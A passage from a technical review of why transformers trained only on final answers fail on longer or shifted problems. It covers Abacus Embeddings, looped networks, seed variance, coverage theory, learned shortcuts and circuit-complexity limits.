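| General Points, Qwen | Fixed | 61% | 23–25% | 0–2% |
| | Varied | 78% | 70–71% | 1–3% |
| General Points, Llama | Fixed | 71% | 0% | 1–2% |
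| | Varied | 82% | 64–72% | 0–4% |

The ranges cover different versions of each test. For instance, the new Sokoban instructions use numbers, letters or random symbols for the moves, and the harder Sokoban puzzles have a larger grid, a second box or both.

Models trained with fixed instructions could still solve the puzzles but ignored what the prompt told them to call the moves. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving them new instructions while accepting only the old words as correct, and Qwen's success rate on Sokoban was 93%. The names of the moves had never changed in training, so the model could succeed without using that part of the prompt. Training with varied instructions made that part necessary, and the success rate under the old words fell to zero.

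The same change did almost nothing for harder puzzles, and in Sokoban it mostly made the results slightly worse. Some General Points tests changed both the instructions and the difficulty, for example by making every picture card worth 12. Qwen's success rate on these tests rose only from 7% to 9%, although it could now follow new card values of 5 or 7. All the Sokoban training puzzles had a six-by-six grid and a single box. As in the subsequence experiment, which used only two list lengths, the training data did not vary the size of the problem.

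## Problems longer than those in training

The subsequence and Sokoban models both struggled when the size of the problem changed. The usual test of this is length generalisation, where a model trains on short problems and is then given longer ones of the same kind. Ordinary transformers have mostly failed this test, even after training on more than a million answers. Some models have succeeded after researchers changed the network instead of adding data.

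### Why short sums don't settle long ones

Suppose one rule for addition adds every column of digits, carrying where necessary, and another does the same but reads only seven digits of each number. Both rules give the same answer for numbers of up to seven digits, so training on ten million more such sums can't favour the correct rule.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a small transformer to add numbers of up to three digits by writing out the steps, then gave it 8465 + 3541. It copied the numbers as 846 and 351, added those correctly, and answered 1197 instead of 12006.

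### Early experiments with larger models and more data

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters. One task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The models trained on answers for strings of 10 to 21 digits and were tested on strings of up to 40. Accuracy was close to perfect at the trained lengths and fell at longer ones, in much the same way for every model size. The same happened with programs that set variables to true or false, where the models trained on programs of 3 to 8 lines and were tested on programs of up to 19.

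Anil and colleagues say that more data didn't help either, although their curves compare only model sizes. Their parity data set already had a million examples. If these were spread evenly over the lengths, they would include almost every possible string of up to 13 digits, so more examples of those lengths would mostly be repeats.

Another of their tests suggests what the models had learned. Every string had 30 digits, with 10 to 20 ones in training and 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% within the trained range. Outside it, accuracy was no better than guessing overall, but alternated between 0% and nearly 100% as the number of ones rose, because the model kept giving the same answer while the correct one switched between odd and even. Anil and colleagues conclude that the model counts the ones all at once and has learned which answer goes with each count, instead of updating the answer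 digit by digit. If so, training gave it no answer for 21 ones. The test strings were the same length as the training strings, so unfamiliar positions can't explain this failure.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, came close to using up the supply of short problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's largest language models, on multiplication answers. Their data covered every problem of these sizes:

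| Digits in the two numbers | Possible problems |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 81 |
| 2 and 1 | 810 |
| 2 and 2 | 8,100 |
| 3 and 1 | 8,100 |
| 3 and 2 | 81,000 |
| 3 and 3 | 810,000 |
| 4 and 1 | 81,000 |
| 4 and 2 | 810,000 |
| Total | 1,799,091 |

Holding out 10% of the problems for validation and 10% for testing left about 1.44 million for training. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training ran for 420,000 steps, or about 60 passes over the data, and that one run cost $50,000 but brought no late improvement on the larger problems.

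The model had already trained on four-fifths of all problems of these sizes, so a scaling curve for them could not go much further. Adding the larger sizes to the training set soon becomes impractical, because there are 81 million products of two four-digit numbers and 8.1 billion of two five-digit numbers.

Dziri and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 failed because of the way it splits numbers into tokens. They trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits, using one token per digit. It failed even on new products of two three-digit numbers, a size it had trained on. This shows that a model can fail to learn multiplication from answers even at familiar sizes, but it doesn't bear on length generalisation. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to the difficulty of learning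 how distant digits depend on each other.

Lee and colleagues found that written steps worked much better than plain answers at familiar lengths. After fine-tuning on 1,000 sums, the largest version of GPT-3 they used scored 34% with plain answers and 99.5% with detailed steps. But neither format helped their small transformer add numbers longer than those in training. After training on about 100,000 plain sums of up to seven digits, it couldn't add eight-digit numbers. It also failed at a length between two it had trained on, as the subsequence models did. The model trained on detailed steps failed at four digits even when the prompt included all the correct steps and it only had to put the digits together. For 8465 + 3541, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

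### How transformers keep track of position

A transformer processes all the tokens of a question together, so it needs a signal of their order, called a position encoding. An absolute encoding adds a different list of numbers to the token at each position. A model that learns these lists during training never learns the ones for positions beyond its longest training example.

Other encodings represent the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding, which many language models use, rotates the vectors the network compares by an angle that depends on each token's position. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that longer numbers produce rotations that didn't occur in training. ALiBi, another such encoding, reduces attention to distant tokens. This suits ordinary text but can interfere with addition, where a carry may affect digits far away.

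Addition is difficult for all of these because the distance between matching digits depends on the length of the numbers. The two units digits are 4 tokens apart in 128 + 367, but 21 tokens apart when the numbers have 20 digits. A model can learn to pair the right digits at every trained length and still fail to pair them correctly in a longer sum.

### Adding 100-digit numbers after training on 20

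McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, designed an encoding to solve this problem, which they call Abacus Embeddings. It works as follows:

1. Write every number, including the answer, with the units digit first.
2. Number the digits from the start of each number, so that all the units digits share one index, all the tens digits share the next, and so on.
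3. During training, start this count at a random value from 1 to 100, using the same value for every number in a batch of examples.
4. Look up a learned list of numbers for each index and add it to the representation of the digit.
5. During testing, always start the count at 1.

For 128 + 367 = 495, the indices look like this:

| Token | 8 | 2 | 1 | + | 7 | 6 | 3 | = | 5 | 9 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
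| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Abacus index in training, starting at 58 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 0 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 0 | 58 | 59 | 60 |
| Abacus index in testing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Digits that belong in the same column now have the same index, however long the numbers are. The random start exposes the model to high indices. Without it, a model trained on 20-digit numbers would never be trained on an index above 21. With starting values up to 100, the digits of those numbers cover every index up to 119 (100 + 20 − 1).

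The models trained on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, and the loss counted only the digits of the answer. On sums of numbers with 21 to 100 digits, a standard transformer with the new encoding averaged 92.9% accuracy, and a looped version, which also adds the original input again at each layer, averaged 99.1%. Both figures are averages over three runs, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. With starting values of up to 101, five looped models scored at least 95% on 120-digit numbers, which are six times the longest training length, compared with 2.5 times for the best earlier result.

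Standard transformers with older encodings did far worse on the same number of examples with the same kind of answers. So the 20 million sums were enough, and the older models did worse because they lacked a built-in assumption that digits of the same place value belong together. People who already knew how to add supplied that assumption, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn it from the answers.

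The range of lengths in training still mattered. McLeish and colleagues kept the data set at 20 million sums and varied the maximum length of the numbers from 10 to 40 digits. Models trained on longer numbers did better on sums of more than 100 digits, partly because longer numbers give the model practice with more indices.

### Reversed digits and position hints change the task

Every model in that comparison used reversed digits, so reversal can't explain the advantage of the new encoding, but it does make addition easier. In the usual order, the first digit of an answer can depend on every column. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, while 4999 + 5001 is 10000. A model that writes the units first needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one. It can work out that carry from the previous column's two input digits and the answer digit it has just written.

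In reversed addition, the answer therefore works partly as a written record of the calculation, and the model gets a new forward pass for each column. Success on four-hop questions, where the answer is just a name, is stronger evidence than success on reversed addition that a model can do many steps before writing anything.

Position hints change the task further by labelling matching digits with the same letter, as in a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. The model no longer has to find the matching digits by position, but it must also write the labels, which doubles the length of the answer.

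Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers are likely to handle longer inputs when a program in RASP-L can solve the task at any length. RASP-L is a small programming language without loops, built from operations that suit a transformer. Counting, sorting and copying a sequence without repeated symbols have such programs, and transformers trained on these tasks generalised to longer inputs. Addition and parity in their usual formats have no known RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to redesign both tasks, and transformers then generalised to longer problems.

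Abacus Embeddings also helped less on other tasks. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each. When the numbers had up to 30 digits, an eight-layer transformer scored 69% with Abacus Embeddings and 55% with an older encoding called FIRE. With up to 30 numbers to sort, it scored 10% with Abacus Embeddings and 21% with FIRE. When both the number of digits and the number of items increased, neither encoding reached 4%. In multiplication, the models were almost perfect on numbers of up to 15 digits, but those were also the longest numbers in training.

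### Networks that take more steps on longer problems

Sorting more numbers takes more work, but an ordinary transformer has the same number of layers for every problem. A recurrent, or looped, transformer can go through its layers more times for longer problems. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained such networks on final answers alone, with the number of loops depending on the length of the problem. These networks handled longer inputs better than the alternatives on tasks such as addition, parity and copying.

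Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, measured how far this approach extends. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, and pairs of them swap balls. The model has to say who holds which ball at the end. It trains on 2 to 10 swaps, sees only the final answer, and loops once for each swap. A program generates new examples throughout training, about 12.8 million in all. The table gives the share of problems with all five balls correct:

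| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, 12 wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Recurrent, 1 layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent, 4 wider layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |

The seven-layer ordinary network and the one-layer recurrent one both scored 100% on new problems of the trained lengths, and they used similar amounts of computation in training. They performed very differently on longer problems, despite training on the same kind and quantity of data. Even the best recurrent networks were close to chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

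The risk of error per swap must rise as problems get longer, because small errors accumulating at a constant rate would cause a much smaller decline than this one. If every swap carried the same risk, a network that scores 99.4% on 11 to 19 swaps should still score about 99% on twice as many, but the larger recurrent network scored 35.1%.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked for the cause inside looped networks trained on chains of up to 11 facts. In one of their two designs, the network stores the current entity at a fixed position and follows one relation per loop. A component of its internal state marks which relation comes next. At the 14th relation of a longer chain, the network took the correct step 93.8% of the time. When they replaced the marked state with that of a relation the network had already used, accuracy fell to 9.4%. Adding the marker back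 restored it to 93.8%. In still longer chains, both the marker and the stored entity deteriorate, and the network rarely corrects its mistakes. The network also reached some correct answers to long problems through shortcuts, without working out every step.

How well looping works also depends on the format of the problem. The swap results above use a single token for each swap and no position encoding. With a standard absolute encoding, the one-layer recurrent network's score on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. When the swaps were also written as sentences, such as "Entity 0 and Entity 3 swapped balls", the score fell to 0.3%, although the network was still perfect at the trained lengths. Jung and colleagues therefore leave open whether the method would work on problems in ordinary language.

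Other recurrent designs have had some success with addition. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) tested models that carry a memory from token to token. They were trained on sums of 1 to 32 digits, with the loss computed only on the answer. The best model averaged 87.2% on longer sums and outperformed an ordinary transformer.

Problems that combine longer inputs with longer calculations remain hard. *ORION* (2026) tests the two separately by extending one to more than three times its training length while holding the other fixed. On one task, the rotary encoding raised accuracy on longer calculations from 2% to 67% but left accuracy on longer inputs at about 19%. When both grew, the baseline score was 0.4%, and adding direct training of the network's internal states, which goes beyond answer-only training, raised it only to 2.2%.

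### Identical runs with different results

Two runs with the same data, network and settings can produce different results, because the random seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers written with reversed digits and position hints, using 200 seeds at each of several model sizes. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test.

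At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on 40-digit sums and a group that did badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped suddenly. One-layer models failed at every width tested, despite perfect accuracy at the trained lengths, so changing the seed can't always fix the problem.

An average can hide such a split. Suppose every run scores either 5% or 95%. If two runs in ten score 95% with 10,000 examples and six in ten do with 100,000, the average rises from 23% to 59%, although no run scores close to either figure. A researcher who trained one model at each size might see the score stay at 5%, jump to 95%, or even fall from 95% to 5%.

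More data can change the proportion of runs that succeed. In another experiment, Zhao, Qin and colleagues reset the final attention layer and output layer of a small pretrained language model, then trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups. Above 20%, every run scored about 25% (random guessing) or higher. The runs were mainly learning to answer in the right format, but the same could happen on a scaling curve for longer problems.

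How a study combines its runs affects its conclusion. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains each network with five seeds and reports the longest inputs that any of the five could handle. This is a sensible test of whether a network can learn a task at all, but it overstates typical performance. McLeish and colleagues report averages because their runs were fairly consistent. They cite earlier work with position hints in which some seeds gave near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums and others gave 0% on 90-digit sums.

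Anil and colleagues found that the learning rate and batch size could also greatly affect a model's performance on longer strings, even when the training data was the same and the in-distribution loss was nearly the same. A researcher who chooses these settings by in-distribution performance alone may therefore miss the ones that generalise.

### What a study needs before it reports a plateau

A flat scaling curve may mean that more data wouldn't help, or only that the experiment stopped too early. To tell the difference, a study needs:

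- Training sets well beyond the size where the curve seems to level off. The curve for four-hop questions looked flat up to one million examples.
- Enough training at each size, with some much longer runs to check for late improvement.
- Scores from many separate runs. If one run in five succeeds, three runs will all fail about half the time, and it takes 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing a success.
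- A count of distinct problems, because a larger set of short problems may consist mostly of repeats.
- The score from a constant guess at each test length.

These would establish a plateau for one network and one kind of training data. Showing that answer-only training itself has reached a limit would also require testing other position encodings, recurrent networks and a wider range of training lengths.

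The plateau in the ten-million-example experiment on subsequences and path counting is evidence only about the particular transformers tested. A different network might do much better with the same examples.

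## What the training answers leave undetermined

Training on sums of numbers with at most seven digits can't teach a model to read an eighth digit, because a rule that reads only seven gives the same answers on those sums. A common explanation of the generalisation gap applies the same reasoning to every kind of shift, holding that many functions fit the training answers but give different answers on the shifted problems. This explanation works well for some shifts, but taken alone it also predicts failures that don't happen.

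### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Answer-only training scores a model only on its answers to the training questions, so two functions that agree on all of them fit the data equally well.
2. Many functions agree on the training questions and disagree on shifted ones.
3. Training tends to settle on a function other than the intended one, often because the network can learn it more easily.
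4. More questions of the same kind eliminate only the functions that get such questions wrong, so the learned function can survive any number of them.

If all four hold, the gap persists however large the training set grows.

The premise about scoring follows from the definition of the loss, and counting shows that many functions fit the training data. With 50 tokens and three-token questions, there are 125,000 possible questions. A training set of 10,000 of them leaves 115,000 unanswered. If each answer is one token, there are 50^115,000 ways to answer the rest, all of which fit the training data perfectly.

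But this count is the same whether the open questions are familiar or shifted. In the largest experiment of Yao and colleagues, the training answers left 14 million four-hop questions open in this sense, and the model answered them correctly. So the argument depends mainly on which function the network learns, and that varies from one network to another. Ordinary and looped transformers trained on the same two-hop questions learned different functions, and only the looped ones could use withheld facts.

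The premise about more data can also be false, because a larger sample sometimes includes rare questions that the learned function gets wrong. A useful explanation must therefore predict which unseen questions a model will answer correctly.

### Inferring answers by swapping

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a criterion that depends only on the data. If two fragments of a question always lead to the same answer in the same context, a learner can swap one for the other.

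The table shows an example training set of nine two-hop questions. Each row is the start of a question, each column is the final relation, and a dash marks a question missing from training. For instance, the advisor of Jennifer's instructor is Ana.

| Start of the question | advisor | teacher | tutor | boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer's instructor | Ana | Ben | – | – |
| Tom's teacher | Ana | Ben | Cara | – |
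| Maria's advisor | – | – | Cara | Dev |
| Paul's tutor | Ana | Eve | – | – |

Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer in every context they share. "Jennifer's instructor" and "Tom's teacher" agree in two contexts, so they are equivalent for k = 1 and k = 2. "Tom's teacher" and "Maria's advisor" share only one context, where both give Cara, so they are equivalent only for k = 1. "Paul's tutor" agrees with "Jennifer's instructor" on the advisor but not on the teacher, so these two are not equivalent.

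The substitution graph has a point for each of the 16 possible questions and a line between any two that differ only by equivalent fragments. The k-coverage is the set of questions that can be reached from a training question by following these lines.

With k = 1, coverage includes five of the seven missing answers. For example, we can find the boss of Jennifer's instructor by replacing "Jennifer's instructor" with "Tom's teacher", then with "Maria's advisor", which gives a training question whose answer is Dev. With k = 2, coverage includes only one missing answer, the tutor of Jennifer's instructor, who must be Cara. No swap leads to an answer for the tutor or boss of Paul's tutor, so coverage includes neither for any k.

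The names of the people in the middle never appear in the table. The learner doesn't need to identify the first three starts as Robert, only to treat them alike. But it can group starts incorrectly. If the training set had left out the question with the answer Eve, "Paul's tutor" would have looked equivalent to "Jennifer's instructor" because they shared one answer.

### Accuracy rises with the evidence

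Chang and colleagues tested the criterion on a task with the same structure. Each question has three tokens. A random table maps the first two to a hidden intermediate token, and a second random table maps the intermediate token and the third token to the answer. They made 70% of the entries in each table available for training and sampled the training questions from combinations of those entries. The main model was a version of GPT-2 with eight layers and 96 million parameters, trained from scratch.

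With 50 tokens and 5,000 training questions, every sampled in-distribution test question was already within coverage for k = 1. A learner that relied on a single shared context could have answered them all, but the transformer needed more evidence. When trained on 10,000 questions for up to 50,000 passes, it learned questions with more supporting contexts sooner, and its accuracy on questions with few supporting contexts still lagged late in training.

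A rough calculation suggests why one context is not enough. About one in 50 of the other starts leads to the same middle token, and about one in 50 of the rest gives the same answer in any particular context by chance. One shared answer is therefore about as likely to be a coincidence as a real equivalence. After two shared answers, a real equivalence is about 50 times as likely as a coincidence.

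The network's internal states fitted this account. Starts that shared a middle token produced similar states, and the similarity was stronger where the data gave more evidence. When Chang and colleagues replaced one of these states with one from a different question, the model's answer tended to change to match.

On test questions outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long training lasted. This is weaker evidence about transformers than it may seem, because each question used at least one table entry that the training data didn't determine. The entries were random, so no learner could have done better. The experiments on withheld facts are a harder test of the network, because the models there had learned each fact separately and still couldn't chain them.

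### How much data full coverage takes

For 50 tokens, the model went from failing to near-perfect in-distribution accuracy at around 20,000 training questions, about a third of the 61,000 available. Chang and colleagues also proved how this requirement grows with the number of tokens, n. A learner that answers correctly whatever lies within k-coverage needs roughly

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

training questions to answer every in-distribution question, ignoring logarithmic factors.

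| Supporting contexts required (k) | Exponent | Effect of doubling the number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 times the data |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| 3 | 2.33 | 5.0 times |
| 10 | 2.45 | 5.5 times |
| No limit | approaches 2.5 | approaches 5.7 times |

The exponent comes from counting shared contexts:

1. There are n³ possible questions, so a training set of N contains any particular one with probability p = N/n³.
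2. Two equivalent starts both appear with a particular third token with probability p². There are n third tokens, so the pair shares about np² contexts.
3. When np² is small, the chance of sharing at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k, apart from a constant.
4. Each start has about n equivalent partners, because n² starts lead to n middle tokens. To link it to at least one of them, n × (np²)^k must be about 1 or more.
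5. Solving for p gives n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

Doubling n multiplies the number of possible questions by eight, so the learner must see a smaller share of them. Chang and colleagues also proved that when k is at least 2, noticeably less data is not enough for some tasks of this kind.

The theorem describes an idealised learner, so it was checked against real networks with 50 to 200 tokens. The experiments measured the smallest training set that brought test accuracy to 99% within 100 passes of the model fitting its training data. The table shows the measured exponents.

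| Task | 68 million parameters | 96 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps in sequence | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Two parallel steps, then a third that combines them | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.17 |
| Three steps in sequence | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

The theorem covers only the first row, where all three exponents fall between 2 and 2.5. The exponent for Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, is also in that range. The amount of data needed grew at much the same rate for a model with about 20 times as many parameters. Yao and colleagues likewise found that larger models needed about as many multi-hop questions as smaller ones.

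The agreement is only a rough test. Each measured threshold could be up to a third too high, and the number of tokens varied only fourfold, so an exponent could be off by about 0.2, nearly half the width of the predicted range.

If the rate measured for two steps continued, 1,000 tokens would need about 17 million questions. That data would improve in-distribution accuracy, but it would not help with questions that depend on table entries missing from training.

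When the models also wrote down the intermediate tokens, the exponent for three steps fell from about 2.6 to 1.76.

### When one token matters twice

Swapping becomes much harder if a token affects the answer in two ways. Suppose that "Jennifer's instructor" and "Tom's teacher" both refer to Robert, but the final answer also depends on whether the question said "instructor" or "teacher". A learner can no longer swap these two starts, because interchangeable starts must share both the middle person and the relation.

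Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. In their version of the task, the second token helps determine the middle token and also feeds directly into the last step. With 50 tokens, about 50 starts lead to each middle token, but on average only about one of those has any particular second token, so nearly all the evidence that helped in the ordinary two-step task is missing.

The model did not reach full accuracy even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available questions. Neither the 1.5-billion-parameter model nor Mamba did noticeably better. After 36,000 passes over the data, the smaller transformer reached 96%, but it had not learned a common representation of the middle token. Its internal states formed a separate group for each combination of middle token and second token. Writing down the middle token improved accuracy but did not solve the problem.

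Many ordinary calculations reuse their inputs like this. In the subsequence task, each number affects the length of the subsequence ending there, and the solver also has to compare it with every later number. Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may help explain why language models struggle with planning, but they didn't test this.

### Rules that reach beyond coverage

Models can, however, generalise beyond coverage by exploiting regularities. Someone who knows that addition is commutative can work out 5 + 3 from 3 + 5, even if no swap in the training data connects the two. Similarly, transformers with Abacus Embeddings added 100-digit numbers after training on 20 digits, although coverage applies to questions of a fixed length and so includes no sums of that length.

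Chang and colleagues treat coverage as the limit of one mechanism, which they call pattern matching, and name two others. A learner can use a property of an operation, such as commutativity or the fact that one input never matters. It can also apply the same operation at several points in a calculation, as looped networks do with withheld facts. They excluded both by using random tables, with a different table for each step.

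The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. If success outside coverage is always attributed to a different mechanism, such success can't refute the theory. And where the tables are random, any learner is guaranteed to fail outside coverage. The more informative predictions are about what happens inside coverage, such as which questions a model will learn first and how much data it will need.

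We also can't tell from coverage whether a network will learn a regularity that would help. Models trained on string operations benefited from composition equivalence, but Chang and colleagues cite the "reversal curse" as a case where models miss a regularity. A model that learns that B is a parent of A often can't answer that A is a child of B. Anyone who knew the rule could easily reverse the relation, but the training sentence alone gives no evidence that it can be reversed.

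### A shortcut that fits every training answer

Even when a task has a regular structure, a network may learn a different rule from the intended one. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied processes that update a state one symbol at a time. In parity, a simple example, the state is "even" or "odd", and each 1 in the input switches it.

The obvious method takes one step per symbol, but a transformer has a fixed and usually much smaller number of layers. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. Such a shortcut can be perfectly correct. For parity, one layer can count all the 1s at once and then check whether the total is even.

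Researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such processes, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every process, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new sequences of the same kind. Training used at most a million sequences, far fewer than there are possible sequences, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

The parity models did worse when the proportion of 1s changed, and their accuracy was lowest for counts that were rare in training. This suggests that they counted the 1s, as the language models fine-tuned by Anil and colleagues seemed to do. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that updates its memory one symbol at a time, made no errors on any proportion or length tested, so the training data was enough for a different network to learn the general rule.

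More randomly sampled data would hardly help the transformer, because sequences with high counts of 1s are so rare. If each of 100 symbols is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the highest count of 1s in a million sequences is typically about 74. Ten million sequences raise it to about 76, and it would take roughly two billion to find one sequence with 80. Including sequences made mostly of 1s would cover those counts with far less data.

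These models also had more guidance than answer-only training provides, because the loss covered the state after every symbol. This gave them the correct parity of the sequence up to each symbol, but no answers for counts or lengths above the training range. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training improved accuracy on longer sequences, but not to 100%.

### A shortcut that training answers contradict

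Some shortcuts fit the training data less well. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the task is to work through equations such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b and give the value of c. Results wrap round after 22, which keeps the numbers small.

When the equations always came in the order of calculation, a 12-layer GPT-2 given answer-only training on problems of up to five steps scored 100% at those lengths, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Measurements inside the network suggested that it computed each result in turn and passed it to the next step.

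When the training data mixed the order of the equations, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. The model seemed to combine the numbers directly, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which gives the right answer in any order. This fails if an equation subtracts a variable, as in b = 3 − a, where the solver has to reverse the signs of the 6 and the 2.

The table shows accuracy on five-step problems with the equations in order, grouped by how many steps subtract a variable. A template is a calculation without its variable names. The shares follow from how Lin and colleagues generated the problems.

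| Steps that subtract a variable | Share of five-step problems | Small model, 25,000 templates | Larger pretrained model, 25,000 | Larger model, 50,000 | Larger model, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 42% | 20% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 21% | 4% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 97% | 89% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3% | 5% | 25% | 47% |

Guessing would score about 4%. Roughly three-quarters of the small model's correct answers come from problems where combining the numbers works.

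Here the training answers favour a better rule over the simple one. About two-thirds of the five-step training problems subtract a variable at least once, and the simple rule gets most of them wrong. The small model still failed to learn a better rule. A larger pretrained model did much better with the same number of templates.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 5% to 47% as the training set grew, with no sign of levelling off. When the equations came in reverse order and three steps subtracted a variable, accuracy rose from 6% to 85% and then 90%. These results are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that more data doesn't correct the underlying flaw. The hardest type makes up one in 256 five-step problems, so the smallest training set had about 100 such templates and the largest about 2,000. Deliberately adding more of that type might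 achieve the same gain with much less data.

The two shortcuts therefore need different remedies. Extra parity sequences from the same distribution almost never contradict the counting rule at high counts, but extra equation problems regularly contradict the habit of combining numbers, and accuracy improves as more are added.

### A theorem about shared beginnings

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why reasoning traces narrow the gap. It starts from the overlap described earlier between the steps for long and short lists. They define coverage differently from Chang and colleagues, as the chance that the steps of a test problem match the beginning of a longer training trace:

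coverage = m / (t × s^L)

Here m is the number of longer training problems, t is the number of test problems, s is the number of possible symbols and L is the test length. The theorem then states that

divergence with traces ≤ (1 − coverage) × divergence without traces

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the test distribution departs from the training distribution.

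In the subsequence task, s is 50 and L is 10, so there are about 98 quadrillion possible lists. Even if all ten million training examples were long ones and there were only one test problem, coverage would be about one in ten billion. The theorem's guaranteed reduction in divergence would then be almost zero. For path counting, where each of 30 positions is open or forbidden, coverage would be about 1% at best. Yet traces greatly raised accuracy on the shifted problems in both tasks.

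Another flaw in the formula is that coverage falls as test problems are added, even though adding them doesn't make any one problem less familiar. The proof also assumes that a trace-trained model does no better than an answer-only model when its steps don't match a training example. Almost no test list has steps that match a training example, yet the trace-trained models did far better.

The divergence is infinite whenever the test includes something with zero probability in training. No complete training problem had ten numbers, so the divergence without traces is infinite. Multiplying it by 0.9999999999 leaves it infinite, so the inequality places no limit on accuracy. The bound based on total variation distance is uninformative on this task for a similar reason.

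The intuition behind the theorem applies even when the test list matches no training list. A trace for sixteen numbers records the best length so far after every number, including the tenth. A function that goes wrong after ten numbers will usually get that step wrong too, and training penalises the error. Answer-only training checks only the final answer for a list of sixteen, so it can't detect the mistake. Traces therefore rule out many functions that fit the final answers.

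Individual steps also recur far more often than whole lists. One common step compares the best length so far with a new length and keeps the larger. With lists of up to sixteen numbers, the model has at most a few hundred such pairs to learn. But training still doesn't match the test exactly, because in training the model writes its tenth step with sixteen numbers in the question. This may be one reason traces didn't close the gap completely.

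## What a network can compute and learn without written steps

Some explanations of answer-only failure place the limit in the network or its training instead of the data. They could apply even when the training answers are enough to identify the right rule. Papers make three different claims of this kind:

- No setting of the network's weights computes the function in a single forward pass.
- Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them.
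- Training finds them, but only with a very large number of examples.

The claims imply different scaling curves. If the network can't compute the function, or never learns it during training, accuracy should be low even on in-distribution problems, so there may be little generalisation gap. If the network only needs more examples, in-distribution accuracy should eventually rise, as it did for four-hop questions.

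### Why a fixed number of layers limits serial work

Each layer of a transformer processes all positions at once, but it needs the previous layer's output. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent calculations can be. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token becomes input to the first layer, and the model can continue the calculation from there.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise using circuits of logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the precision of its numbers grows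 no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, by working out one gate per token.

Most complexity theorists believe that some simple serial problems lie outside TC0. One is combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects, as in the ball-swapping task described earlier. Li and colleagues trained transformers on such problems, using fresh examples throughout. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the score expected from guessing among five positions.

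They also tested whether written steps help only by providing more labels. In their "hint" condition, the model had to output each partial result at the matching input position but never read its outputs back. This gave it the same labels as trace training without the extra serial computation. Hints were enough for shallow networks to add numbers modulo 7, a problem in TC0, at moderate lengths, but not to solve the rearrangements. That failure is consistent with a limit on what the networks can compute, but they may instead have failed to learn a solution they could compute.

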